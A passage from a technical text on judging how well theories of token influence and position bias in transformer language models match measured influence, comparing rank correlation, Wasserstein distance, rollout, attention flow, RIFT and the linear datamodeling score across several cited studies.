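A theory of position bias often predicts how much influence each position has, as well as the order of the positions. The Wasserstein distance tests these amounts. For two profiles over n positions that each add up to one,

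distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (n − 1), summed from k = 1 to n − 1

F(k) is the total predicted influence of positions 1 to k, and G(k) is the total measured influence of the same positions. The distance ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles concentrated at opposite ends of the prompt.

The averages in the first example, 8, 7, 6.5 and 5, correspond to shares of 0.30, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19. Three theories might predict the following:

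| Predicted shares | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.970, 0.015, 0.010, 0.005 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.245, 0.248, 0.252, 0.255 | −1 | 0.07 |

The first two theories have the same ρ, although the second puts nearly all the influence on one position. The third has the smallest distance even though it predicts the wrong order, because the predicted and measured profiles are both fairly flat. A small distance therefore doesn't show that a theory predicts the direction of a trend correctly. Unlike ρ, the distance also has no fixed chance level, so the analyst has to supply a baseline, and a flat profile is a good choice.

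The distance penalises errors more the further they misplace influence. Moving 10% of the influence to a neighbouring position adds a very small penalty, while moving it to the other end of the prompt adds 0.1. This is sensible for profiles, where neighbouring positions play similar roles, but less so for the tokens of one prompt, where the neighbour of a decisive word may be a comma.

### Two measures, two preferred theories

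In the February 2026 version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues reported both ρ and the Wasserstein distance. They measured the profiles of five models on three text collections (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Wikipedia) and compared them with three variants of rollout:

- attention-only, which leaves out the residual connections (λ = 1) and the effect of the text on attention
- residual-aware, which uses a measured λ for each layer but still leaves out the text
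- residual-aware with constant content, which adds a simplified average effect of the text, with one value for a position's attention to itself and another for its attention to every other position

The distances on FineWeb-Edu for prompts of 256 tokens were:

| Model | Layers | Attention-only | Residual-aware | Residual-aware with constant content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falcon-rw-7b | 36 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
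| mpt-7b | 32 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| mpt-30b | 48 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| bloom-7b | 30 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| bloom-176b | 70 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Both residual-aware variants are much closer to the measurements than attention-only rollout, but it is less clear which of the two is better. In 4 of the 15 combinations of model and text collection, one variant has the higher ρ and the other has the smaller distance. For bloom-176b on FineWeb-Edu, including the content term worsens ρ from 0.91 to 0.83 but improves the distance from 0.08 to 0.01. Including the term also lowers both ρ and the distance for bloom-176b on the other two collections and for mpt-7b on Wikipedia.

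A likely explanation is that the content term moves influence from early positions to recent ones. This can put the right amount of influence in each part of the prompt, which reduces the distance, while misordering positions in the middle, where the profile is low and many positions have similar influence. Those errors lower ρ because it weights all positions equally. The distance of 0.01 matters more for a theory that predicts the amount of influence at each position, but the lower ρ still indicates that the finer details of the curve are wrong.

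The preferred variant also depends on prompt length, so testing at only one length would have suggested too general a conclusion. With 256 tokens, the content term reduces the distance in 10 of the 15 combinations. With 2,048 tokens, it reduces the distance in only one and increases it in 12, with two ties. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore describe the version without content as the closest match for most of the longer prompts.

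### The change to distances alone

The October 2026 version bases its main results on distances. It covers ten models and the same three text collections, for a total of 30 settings. Five models use ALiBi and five use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating the vectors that determine attention. The mean distance is 0.62 for attention-only rollout and 0.09 for the new method. The reproduction notes define the distance and don't mention a rank correlation.

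The 0.62 is a weak baseline because attention-only rollout puts almost all the influence on the first token. The distance from such a prediction to the measured profile is the average position of the measured influence, on a scale from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. At 0.62, the measured influence is closer to the end of the prompt on average, so putting everything on the first token is the worst possible prediction.

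A flat profile has an average position of 0.5. Two profiles are always at least as far apart as their average positions, so a flat prediction would have a mean distance of at least 0.12. The new method's distance of 0.09 is lower than this minimum, and this comparison is more informative than the one with 0.62. The size of the improvement depends on the flat profile's actual distance, which could be well above 0.12.

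Part of the improvement over the earlier version comes from a new formula for λ. The old formula divided the size of the attention update by the combined sizes of the update and the residual vector. The new one also depends on whether the two vectors reinforce or cancel each other. On FineWeb-Edu, the new formula reduces the mean distance over the ten models from 0.24 to 0.10. It helps all five RoPE models but only two of the five original models, falcon-rw-7b and mpt-30b. The other three get worse, including bloom-7b, whose distance rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

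The column labels differ between versions. In the earlier tables, column (b) is residual-aware rollout. In the October table that compares ways of setting λ, column (b) is rollout with λ fixed at one half, and residual-aware rollout is in column (c). A reader who compared column (b) across versions would wrongly conclude that the distance for bloom-176b had risen from 0.08 to 0.65.

Prompt length can cause similar confusion. The February version gives a length of 2,048 tokens for the samples used to estimate λ, but not for the influence profiles. Its distances for bloom-176b, 0.08 and 0.01, match those in a later table for 256 tokens, so the profiles probably had 256 positions.

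### A formula for untrained models

Chowdhury derives a position profile for models that have had no training. In such a model, attention is spread almost evenly over the current and all earlier positions. If x is a token's position divided by the length of the prompt, and the model has L layers and no residual connections, the token's influence on the last position is

influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(L − 1) / (L − 1)!

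Early tokens have more influence because information from them can reach the end by more routes. With residual connections, the formula becomes a weighted sum over r, the number of layers in which the information moves by attention instead of staying where it is:

influence(x) = Σ C(L, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(L − r) (ln(1/x))^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!, summed from r = 1 to L

C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose those r layers, and α is the weight on attention, like λ in rollout. The separate spike at the last position has size (1 − α)^L.

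The ρ of 0.99 and distance of 0.02 that Chowdhury reports come from an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers. The two numbers test different parts of the theory. Apart from the spike, the predicted curve falls from the beginning of the prompt to the end, and any other falling curve has exactly the same ranks:

| Curve | Share of influence in the first tenth | Average position |
|---|---|---|
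| 1/x | 72% | 0.12 |
| ln(1/x), the formula for two layers without residual connections | 33% | 0.25 |
| 1 − x | 19% | 0.33 |

These curves would all have the same ρ with any measured profile. A ρ of 0.99 therefore confirms that influence declines through the prompt, but it provides no evidence for the logarithms. The distance does distinguish the curves. For example, 1/x and 1 − x are 0.21 apart.

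ρ is equally uninformative about α. Changing α leaves the order of the positions unchanged, except possibly for the rank of the last one. But the average position of the predicted influence, including the spike, is (1 − α/2)^L. With 24 layers, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 moves this average from 0.29 to 0.08, and the two predicted profiles are 0.21 apart. A distance of 0.02 is about a tenth of that, so it is good evidence that the predicted shape is close to the measured one. Chowdhury describes α as a fitted parameter. If the fit used the same measured profile, the small distance shows that one member of this family of curves matches the data, which is easier to achieve than predicting the curve in advance.

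Chowdhury also reports a ρ of 0.99 between untrained models with and without RoPE, and takes this as confirmation that RoPE doesn't affect the profile before training. The theoretical argument for this is strong, because rotating random vectors doesn't change their distribution. The correlation adds little evidence, since two falling curves can have a ρ of 0.99 even if their shapes are quite different. The Wasserstein distance between the two measured profiles would be a better test.

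A high rank correlation is harder to achieve for trained models, because their profiles are usually U-shaped and the theory has to predict how early positions rank against late ones. The results of Herasimchyk and colleagues vary accordingly. In the full February results, the correlations for residual-aware rollout without the content term range from 0.48 to 0.98, so for at least one model and text collection the theory ordered the positions much less accurately than the range of 0.88 to 0.98 that Chowdhury quotes suggests.

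## Which tokens, output positions and layers enter the ranking

Before computing a correlation, the analyst has to choose which tokens to rank, which outputs to measure their influence on, and which layers and heads to use for the prediction. Any of these choices can change ρ by several tenths, even when the model, theory and prompts stay the same.

### The first token and the output position's own token

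Some tokens have extreme scores for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text. The first token often attracts heavy attention as an "attention sink", and Liu and colleagues use this to explain raised gradient influence early in some of their prompts. The token at the output position also scores highly, because the residual connection carries it straight to the output. Maiorca and colleagues found that its median share of the total influence on each output was between 22% and 48%, depending on the model.

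Suppose a theory correctly ranks the two most influential tokens first and second and orders the rest at random. Its expected ρ is 0.49 for a 10-token prompt but only 0.06 for a 100-token prompt. Top-k overlap remains misleading even for the longer prompt, where its expected value at k = 5 is 0.42, compared with 0.05 by chance.

A single token can also make a good prediction look poor. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural, using the final vector of a classification token. In the first layer, the attention weights from this token had a mean ρ of 0.69 with the replacement effects, while rollout had only 0.32. But rollout there only halves every attention weight and adds one half to the classification token's own score, which puts that token first and leaves the others in the same order. The two correlations would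 therefore be equal if the classification token were left out of the ranking.

If a theory is meant to identify influential words, the analyst should remove the two special tokens from both lists before ranking the rest. If it is a theory of position bias, the analyst should keep them, since the theory may make a specific prediction about the ends of the prompt. When the purpose is unclear, it is best to report results with and without the special tokens.

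Resetting an attention sink's score to the average is riskier than removing the sink from the ranking. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to weight tokens during training, resets the first few tokens of a response to the average weight because they are usually unimportant opening phrases. That is reasonable for training weights, but when scores are long-tailed, the average is higher than most of them. In the eight-token example, the average is 0.125, more than the measured influence of six of the tokens.

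### Delimiters and template tokens

Chat models wrap each message in template tokens, which mark where a turn begins and who is speaking. If a prompt has 20 template tokens and 20 words, and every word has higher predicted and measured influence than every template token, the expected ρ is 0.75 even when the predicted order within each group is random. Most of that agreement disappears if the analyst ranks only the words.

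Punctuation could cause the same problem, so Maiorca and colleagues tested for it when comparing attention scores across 67 models. The mean ρ between one model and the average of the others was 0.867 with all characters included and 0.873 without punctuation and whitespace, so those characters didn't create the agreement. This check is easy to repeat when comparing predicted and measured influence.

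### Merging tokens into words or sentences

Readers usually want scores for words rather than tokens. Suppose one word has three tokens with scores of 0.10 each, and another is a single token with a score of 0.20. Adding the scores puts the three-token word first (0.30 against 0.20), but averaging them puts it second (0.10 against 0.20).

Adding token scores within each word can make predicted and measured scores correlate only because some words have more tokens than others. For example, if half the words have one token and half have three, the predicted and measured token scores are unrelated, and each set's standard deviation equals its mean, then Pearson's r between the word scores is about 0.33 when token scores are added and about 0 when they are averaged.

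Adding up the scores of a word's pieces makes sense for rollout, whose scores are shares of a total. It is less suitable for replacement effects, because the pieces can interact. Replacing the whole word at once measures their joint effect. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) similarly measures influence by removing whole sentences, and one of its predictions adds up the attention to each sentence's tokens. A long sentence may well have more influence than a short one. The number of tokens is therefore a useful baseline, and an attention score that predicts influence no better than this baseline adds little.

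Maiorca and colleagues score characters instead of words, giving each character the score of its token. This lets them compare models with different tokenisers, but a ten-letter token then counts ten times as much as a comma.

### Scoring only some of the tokens

To save computation, some researchers score only a sample of tokens, as Jin and colleagues do with 12 per prompt. Random sampling leaves the expected correlation almost unchanged but makes the measured correlation noisier. For unrelated scores, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.30 with 12 tokens and 0.10 with 100.

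Choosing tokens by their predicted scores changes the expected correlation. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the correlation, r, is 0.30 over the whole prompt. If the analyst measures only the tokens with the highest 10% and lowest 10% of predicted scores, r rises to 0.49. It falls to 0.13 if the analyst measures only the highest 10%. Papers should therefore state how they chose the tokens as well as how many they scored.

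### One output position or many

The simplest option is to explain only the last position's prediction, as Liu and colleagues do. This is right when that prediction is the answer of interest, but one position can be unrepresentative. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), which uses attention to estimate which prompt tokens matter, warns that the last position's attention favours the first few tokens and nearby tokens. It therefore generates several more tokens and averages the attention from all of them.

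Analysts can instead compute ρ separately for each output position and average the results. Under a causal mask, however, only t tokens can influence output position t, so the rankings for early positions are short. With one token ρ is undefined, and with two it is 1 or −1 unless they tie. The rank of the output position's own token also affects ρ more in short rankings. A theory that correctly ranks this token first and orders the others at random has an expected ρ of 3/(t + 1). In a 20-token prompt, that is 0.14 at the last position but averages 0.34 over positions 2 to 20. Excluding the output position's own token and starting at, say, position 20 of a longer prompt largely avoids these problems.

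### Why a plain sum favours early tokens

The third option is to add up each token's influence on all the outputs it can reach. This example has four tokens, and every individual effect equals 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on output 1 | 1 | masked | masked | masked |
| Effect on output 2 | 1 | 1 | masked | masked |
| Effect on output 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | masked |
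| Effect on output 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over unmasked outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Summing a token's effects over output positions can rank token 1 first only because the causal mask lets it affect more outputs than later tokens. If both the predicted and the measured scores are summed this way, the mask alone can produce a high correlation. With 100 tokens, if the individual predicted and measured effects are unrelated and each set has a standard deviation equal to its mean, Pearson's r between the two sets of sums is about 0.94.

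Abnar and Zuidema's own model had no causal mask, but they warned that masking would bias rollout towards early tokens, and they advised researchers to first correct for how many tokens each position can attend to. *KVpop* (2026) predicts which tokens a model can drop from its memory. It corrects summed attention by dividing each token's total by the number of later positions that can attend to it.

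This division isn't enough if the scores for each output add up to one, as attention weights and rollout scores do, because early outputs divide that total among fewer tokens. With equal shares, token 1 receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from the four outputs, an average of 0.52, while token 4 averages 0.25. Multiplying each output's shares by the number of tokens it can see makes these averages equal.

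Averages can also favour late tokens, because influence usually declines with distance. Maiorca and colleagues found that it falls roughly as a power of distance, with an exponent of one half to two thirds. If a token's effect on the output d positions later is 1/√(d + 1), the first token in a 100-token prompt has a sum of 18.6 and an average of 0.19, while the last token has 1 for both. Summing and averaging then rank all 100 tokens in exactly opposite orders.

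One solution is to score every token on the same number of later outputs, such as the next 50. Another is to score only outputs that come after all the tokens being ranked. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does this by averaging the attention from a response to the context before it. Every context token can affect every response token, so the causal mask does not bias the ranking toward earlier ones.

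### Summed attention against summed gradients

Maiorca and colleagues provide the most detailed test of influence summed over outputs. Their prediction, marginal attention, multiplies the attention weights by the size of each head's output, averages the results over output positions, and sums them over all heads and layers. Their measurement uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to a token's embedding. They compute its norm for each output the token can affect, then add up the norms. This version of gradient influence covers all the logits instead of one chosen output f.

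Predicted and measured token influence were compared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 336 attention heads, on 85 documents. Exact Jacobian norms would have taken too much compute, so they were estimated from random projections at a sample of output positions. Both scores are sums over outputs and share a bias towards early tokens, but position effects were removed before the correlation was computed.

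| Comparison | Mean ρ per document |
|---|---|
| Marginal attention, weighted by the size of the heads' outputs | 0.635 |
| Marginal attention, using attention weights alone | 0.534 |
| Attention from one document, gradients from another | 0.022 |

The near-zero result for mismatched documents means that the agreement depends on the particular text. Agreement was lowest for European Parliament proceedings, which contain a lot of non-English text.

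A simplified model with one layer and fixed attention weights shows why the weighting helps. Each head contributes its attention weight times a fixed matrix to the Jacobian. Weighted marginal attention adds up the sizes of these contributions as they act on the token's own vector, whereas the Jacobian norm is the size of their sum. The two can differ greatly if the contributions cancel. In four trained models, there was little cancellation, as the norm of the sum was at most 17% smaller than it would have been if the contributions were at right angles.

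A ρ of 0.635 is good evidence that marginal attention predicts which tokens have a lot of influence overall. It is much weaker evidence about any particular output, because a token that decides one answer and affects nothing else has a low total influence. The agreement may also come partly from the text rather than from how this model uses attention. Mamba and RWKV-4 have no attention mechanism, yet their gradient influence agrees with the marginal attention of transformers about as well as a transformer's does. A useful baseline would be to predict Qwen's gradient influence from another model's attention. If Qwen's own attention predicted it better, the difference would be evidence about Qwen in particular.

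Maiorca and colleagues also compared 16 models on 100 documents, using estimates of influence that take less compute. These estimates are based on the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. The table shows the mean ρ between one model's scores and the average of the other models' scores.

| Score | All other models | Models from other families only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.772 | 0.677 |
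| Estimated sensitivity to substitution | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| Gradient × input | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| Attention weights alone | 0.861 | 0.808 |

The choice of estimate changes the agreement between models by up to 0.12, although all three estimates use the same gradients. Attention has the highest agreement, but scores could agree closely across models and still measure influence poorly, so these numbers don't establish which estimate is most accurate.

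### One correlation per layer

When each layer provides its own prediction, the analyst can report a correlation for every layer, pick one layer, average the correlations, or combine the layers' scores before correlating. Abnar and Zuidema report every layer, which lets readers compare these options.

Their transformer had six layers with eight heads each and was 96% accurate. They averaged the heads within each layer and measured replacement effects on the probability of the correct answer. Besides raw attention and rollout, they tested attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input token to the classification token. These are the mean correlations with replacement effects over 2,000 sentences:

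| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention predicts measured token influence less well after the first layer because the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens. A large weight on position 5 in layer 4 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is using the fifth token. Rollout and attention flow trace the weights back to the input tokens, and their correlations with measured influence rise with depth.

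The advantage of rollout depends on how one summarises the table:

| Summary | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Last layer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mean over layers | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The last layer is the fairest comparison for rollout, because rollout includes the whole network only at that layer. But raw attention from the first layer does almost as well and is simpler to compute, so a paper that reported only the last layer would exaggerate the benefit of rollout.

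The gap is also smaller when influence is measured with gradients. The correlation for raw attention starts at 0.53, falls to −0.06 in layer 3 and rises to 0.46 in layer 6. For rollout it rises from 0.22 to 0.54, and for attention flow it reaches 0.61.

Correlations with replacement effects varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.52 for raw attention and 0.24 to 0.27 for rollout. Raw attention in layer 4 had a mean correlation of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so it ordered the tokens well in some sentences and almost backwards in others.

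The correlations were much lower for a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema repeated the gradient comparison on 100 sentences with a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews. Every mean correlation was between 0.08 and 0.14, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Rollout and attention flow did slightly better than raw attention in the last layer, but none of the three predicted gradient influence well. The 0.71 is therefore evidence about rollout only for one small model on one grammatical task.

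### Combining layers and heads before correlating

Averaging the layers' scores before correlating them with measured influence can give a much higher correlation than averaging the layers' separate correlations. If each of 24 layers has a correlation of 0.30 with measured influence and their errors are independent, the averaged scores have a correlation of 0.84. Real layers share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

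Averaging works badly when only a few heads are informative. If one head out of 24 predicts influence perfectly and the others are unrelated noise with the same variance, the averaged scores have a correlation of only 0.20 with influence. *Speculative Prefill* instead takes the maximum over layers and heads, so a token scores high if any head attends to it strongly. But one uninformative head can then put a token at the top of the ranking by giving it a large weight.

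Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) learn a weight for each attention head. Their method, AT2, removes random parts of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and chooses the weights that best predict the effects. On separate test examples, AT2 consistently outperformed the plain average of all heads, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Weights learned from a general dataset worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself. Attention can therefore contain useful information about influence even when the average across heads predicts it poorly.

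### Choosing the best layer on the test prompts

If an analyst picks the layer with the highest correlation and reports that correlation on the same prompts, the result will be too high on average. Suppose no layer predicts influence, and the analyst tests 20 prompts with 12 scored tokens each. The mean ρ for one layer has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, but the best of 24 independent layers has an expected mean ρ of about 0.13, and the best of 336 heads about 0.20.

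Choosing a different layer for each prompt biases ρ much more. The best of 24 layers on a single prompt has an expected ρ of over 0.5, and averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce it. Scores from real layers are correlated, which reduces all these biases but doesn't remove them.

Selection bias has little effect on Abnar and Zuidema's results, because with 2,000 sentences the standard error of their 0.69 correlation is below 0.01. But a large sample doesn't ensure that the chosen layer suits another model. In DistilBERT, the first layer's correlation with gradients was only 0.12. The solution is to choose the layer in advance or on separate prompts, as AT2 does with its head weights, and report the result on prompts not used in that choice.

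### Ranking ablated contexts instead of tokens

Some researchers rank altered versions of the context instead of the tokens within it. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, in 2023 to evaluate scores for training examples. For a language model's context, it works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences or tokens.
2. Remove a random subset and record the probability that the model now gives to its original response.
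3. Add up the predicted scores of the sources that remain.
4. Repeat this many times and compute ρ between the sums and the probabilities.

In their 2024 tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used sentences as sources, averaging 32 to 166 per context across datasets. They computed the LDS for each sentence of the response and averaged the results. Their method, ContextCite, fits a linear model to the effects of random removals and uses its coefficients as scores. With only 32 removals, it matched or beat all the baselines. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, and rollout was one of several extra baselines they found less effective. AT2 later achieved an LDS similar to that of this kind of linear model without new removals for each response.

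An LDS is a Spearman's ρ, but it isn't comparable with a ρ over tokens. The eight-token example makes the difference clear. Suppose the effects of removing tokens add up, each removal keeps every token with probability one half, and P and Q assign the measured values to the tokens in their own orders. The last column below is Pearson's r between predicted and actual sums over all 256 possible contexts. (The LDS uses ranks of the sums, so its values would differ somewhat.)

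| Theory | ρ over tokens | r over ablated contexts |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| Q | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Same score for every token | undefined | 0.55 |

P does much better over contexts because the result depends mainly on whether token A remains. The theory that gives every token the same score gets 0.55, ahead of Q, because contexts that keep more tokens usually keep more influence. Equal scores are therefore an essential baseline for the LDS. Keeping the same number of tokens in every context would remove the equal-score theory's advantage, and r would then equal Pearson's r between the token scores, which is 0.997 for P and 0.14 for Q.

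The LDS also depends on the sizes of the predicted scores. Squaring positive scores or adding a constant to them leaves ρ over tokens unchanged but can change the order of their sums. If a theory predicts only an order, the LDS can't be computed until someone assigns scores to the tokens.

The LDS tests the effect of removing several sources together, so it can reveal the influence of repeated facts, which single replacements can miss. But a sum of scores can't represent every such interaction. Suppose a model answers correctly if it has either of two sentences. Scoring each sentence ½ gives an LDS of 0.82 over the four possible contexts, the highest that additive scores can reach. The same scores also give 0.82 if the model needs both sentences. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes this limit of additive scores for training examples, and recommends also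 testing direct predictions for whole subsets when a theory provides them.

Researchers often report the LDS alongside the top-k log-probability drop, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes. The top-k drop measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together. It directly tests whether those sources matter as a group, but it doesn't evaluate the rest of the ranking.

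## Judging a correlation against token position and measurement noise

Judging a correlation requires a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the highest correlation that a simple predictor, such as token position, reaches on the same prompts. The ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect theory could reach, and it depends on the measurement's reliability, which is the agreement between two repeated measurements. A ρ of 0.6 is poor if ranking the tokens from last to first gives 0.55, but good if no simple predictor exceeds 0.1 and two measurements of the same influence agree at only 0.65. Jin and colleagues report figures for both the floor and the ceiling.

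### The RIFT study

The RIFT method scores each token by its route of least resistance to the output position. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, storing the lowest resistance from each position to the output, so a single pass scores every token. One very weak link gives a route a high resistance, so a token scores well only if every link on its best route is fairly strong. For the token that contains the answer, the best route nearly always moves between positions only once.

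Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on 576 prompts with four models, which were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the prompts are synthetic and contain records such as "river: M" hidden in background prose. The model has to answer with a letter by looking up one record, following a chain of two, or giving the first of two conflicting values. The other 128 prompts are questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

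In each synthetic prompt, the 12 scored tokens are the words of the relevant records, up to six words from other records, and some filler words. Each reported ρ is a mean over the 64 prompts in a dataset.

The researchers had originally expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes, to work, but it failed on a first set of prompts, while the single best route did well. Before measuring influence on new prompts, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and a decision rule. The rule required RIFT to beat token distance, rollout and attention flow in every dataset, with a 95% confidence interval above zero, and RIFT passed all 27 comparisons.

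| Model and prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT with one replacement | RIFT with the average of two | Best of the three baselines | Strongest attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, mixed layout | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, mixed | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
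| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, interleaved | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mixed | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B instruct, Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

(The interleaved layout always places prose between the records, while the mixed layout sometimes places it in a block before them. The last two columns are calculated from rounded differences.)

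RIFT's correlation with the average of two replacements is between 0.52 and 0.68, and none of the three original baselines exceeds 0.37. The last column shows a stronger baseline, which Jin and colleagues added after the main test. It scores each token by the largest attention weight it receives from the output position in any layer, which is simpler than finding a route. RIFT leads the original baselines by at least 0.23, but it leads this one by only 0.03 to 0.20. The evidence that RIFT predicts influence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that finding the whole route is necessary.

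### Position as a baseline

Token position is the most important baseline because the structure of a causal model can make a score depend on position whatever the text says. If the output position is d tokens after the scored token and the model has L layers, the number of routes between them is

number of routes = C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Jin and colleagues prove that if all links were equally strong, attention flow would increase linearly with distance from the output and rollout roughly as the distance to the power L − 1. RIFT would give every token the same score.

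Real links vary in strength, but the position effect remains. The next table shows results from the exploratory prompts. Each cell gives the result for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then the instruction-tuned version. A negative correlation with closeness means that the score favours early tokens.

| Score | ρ with closeness to the output | ρ with measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention flow | −1.00, −1.00 | −0.13, 0.00 |
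| Effective resistance | −0.96, −0.91 | −0.14, −0.01 |
| Rollout | −0.73, −0.60 | 0.02, 0.28 |
| RIFT | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.59, 0.62 |

In the main test, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. Rollout also favored early tokens, and its correlation with closeness ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across the nine datasets. Measured influence was nearly independent of position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12, so favoring early tokens couldn't help either method predict it. Attention flow did much better in Abnar and Zuidema's classifier, perhaps because that model has no causal mask.

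The floor also depends on the prompts. On the 34 prompts that require chaining two records, those records often come right before the question, and token distance alone has a ρ of 0.50 with measured influence. RIFT reaches 0.68 there, so its lead over token distance is much smaller than on the other tasks, and an average over all the prompts would hide the difference.

Token distance can also be too weak a baseline, because it only fits influence that rises or falls steadily with position. Suppose eight tokens have measured ranks of 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so that influence is highest at both ends of the prompt. Ranking the tokens from last to first gives a ρ of −0.19, and ranking them from first to last gives 0.19. But if every prompt had this pattern, position would completely determine the ranking. A better baseline is the average measured rank at each position, calculated from separate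 prompts. This average can rise and fall any number of times across positions, and it doesn't depend on the text of the prompt being tested.

### When position is what the theory predicts

When a study is about a position profile, the position baseline would be the result itself, and the theory requires a strong relation to position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), for example, aggregates gradient-based scores by position to isolate each layer's position bias.

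Herasimchyk and colleagues' success with a form of rollout therefore doesn't contradict rollout's failure in the RIFT study. Herasimchyk's profiles average out most of the effect of individual words, whereas Jin and colleagues score the words that decide an answer, which can appear almost anywhere in the prompt. The two studies also measure influence differently and use different values of λ.

### Removing position from both rankings

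A baseline shows how well position predicts influence, but not how much of a theory's agreement remains without it. To find out, the analyst can remove the position effect from both rankings:

1. Rank the tokens of each prompt by predicted influence and by measured influence.
2. Divide the prompt into bins by relative position, such as the first tenth, the second tenth and so on.
3. Subtract the mean rank in each bin from the ranks of its tokens, separately for the two rankings.
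4. Correlate what is left.
5. Repeat the calculation with the predictions for one prompt and the measurements from another.

In this example, two tokens share each bin.

| Position | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Bin mean, both rankings | Predicted remainder | Measured remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
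| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The original ρ is 0.90, but the correlation between the remainders is −1. The theory correctly predicts that influence falls through the prompt, but it is wrong about every pair of neighbouring tokens.

Wide bins remove only part of the position effect. Suppose a steady trend across positions accounts for 80% of the variance in both scores and the rest is unrelated. The correlation is 0.80 before the correction, 0.50 with two bins and 0.04 with ten. But each bin needs several tokens, because a token alone in its bin has a remainder of zero. With only 12 scored tokens, it is better to subtract from each token's rank the average rank at the same relative position in many other prompts.

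The mismatched prompts in step 5 are a check on whether the correction worked. Before the correction, the mismatched correlation measures how much agreement comes from what the prompts share, including position and any common template. After the correction, it should be close to zero. If the prompts have different lengths, the analyst can match tokens by relative position.

Using 50 bins, Maiorca and colleagues found mismatched correlations of about 0.02, both between marginal attention and gradient influence and between the marginal attention of different models. They also found that position alone did not predict the corrected scores.

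Removing position can also raise a correlation. For the instruction-tuned model in the exploratory prompts, rollout had a ρ of −0.60 with closeness and 0.28 with measured influence, which was itself unrelated to position. The formula for a partial correlation then gives

0.28 / √(1 − 0.60²) = 0.35

This is only approximate, because the inputs are averages over prompts. It suggests that rollout contains some information about the text, which its position bias partly hides. Jin and colleagues note that they didn't test versions of rollout or attention flow that correct for position.

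### When removing position discards real signal

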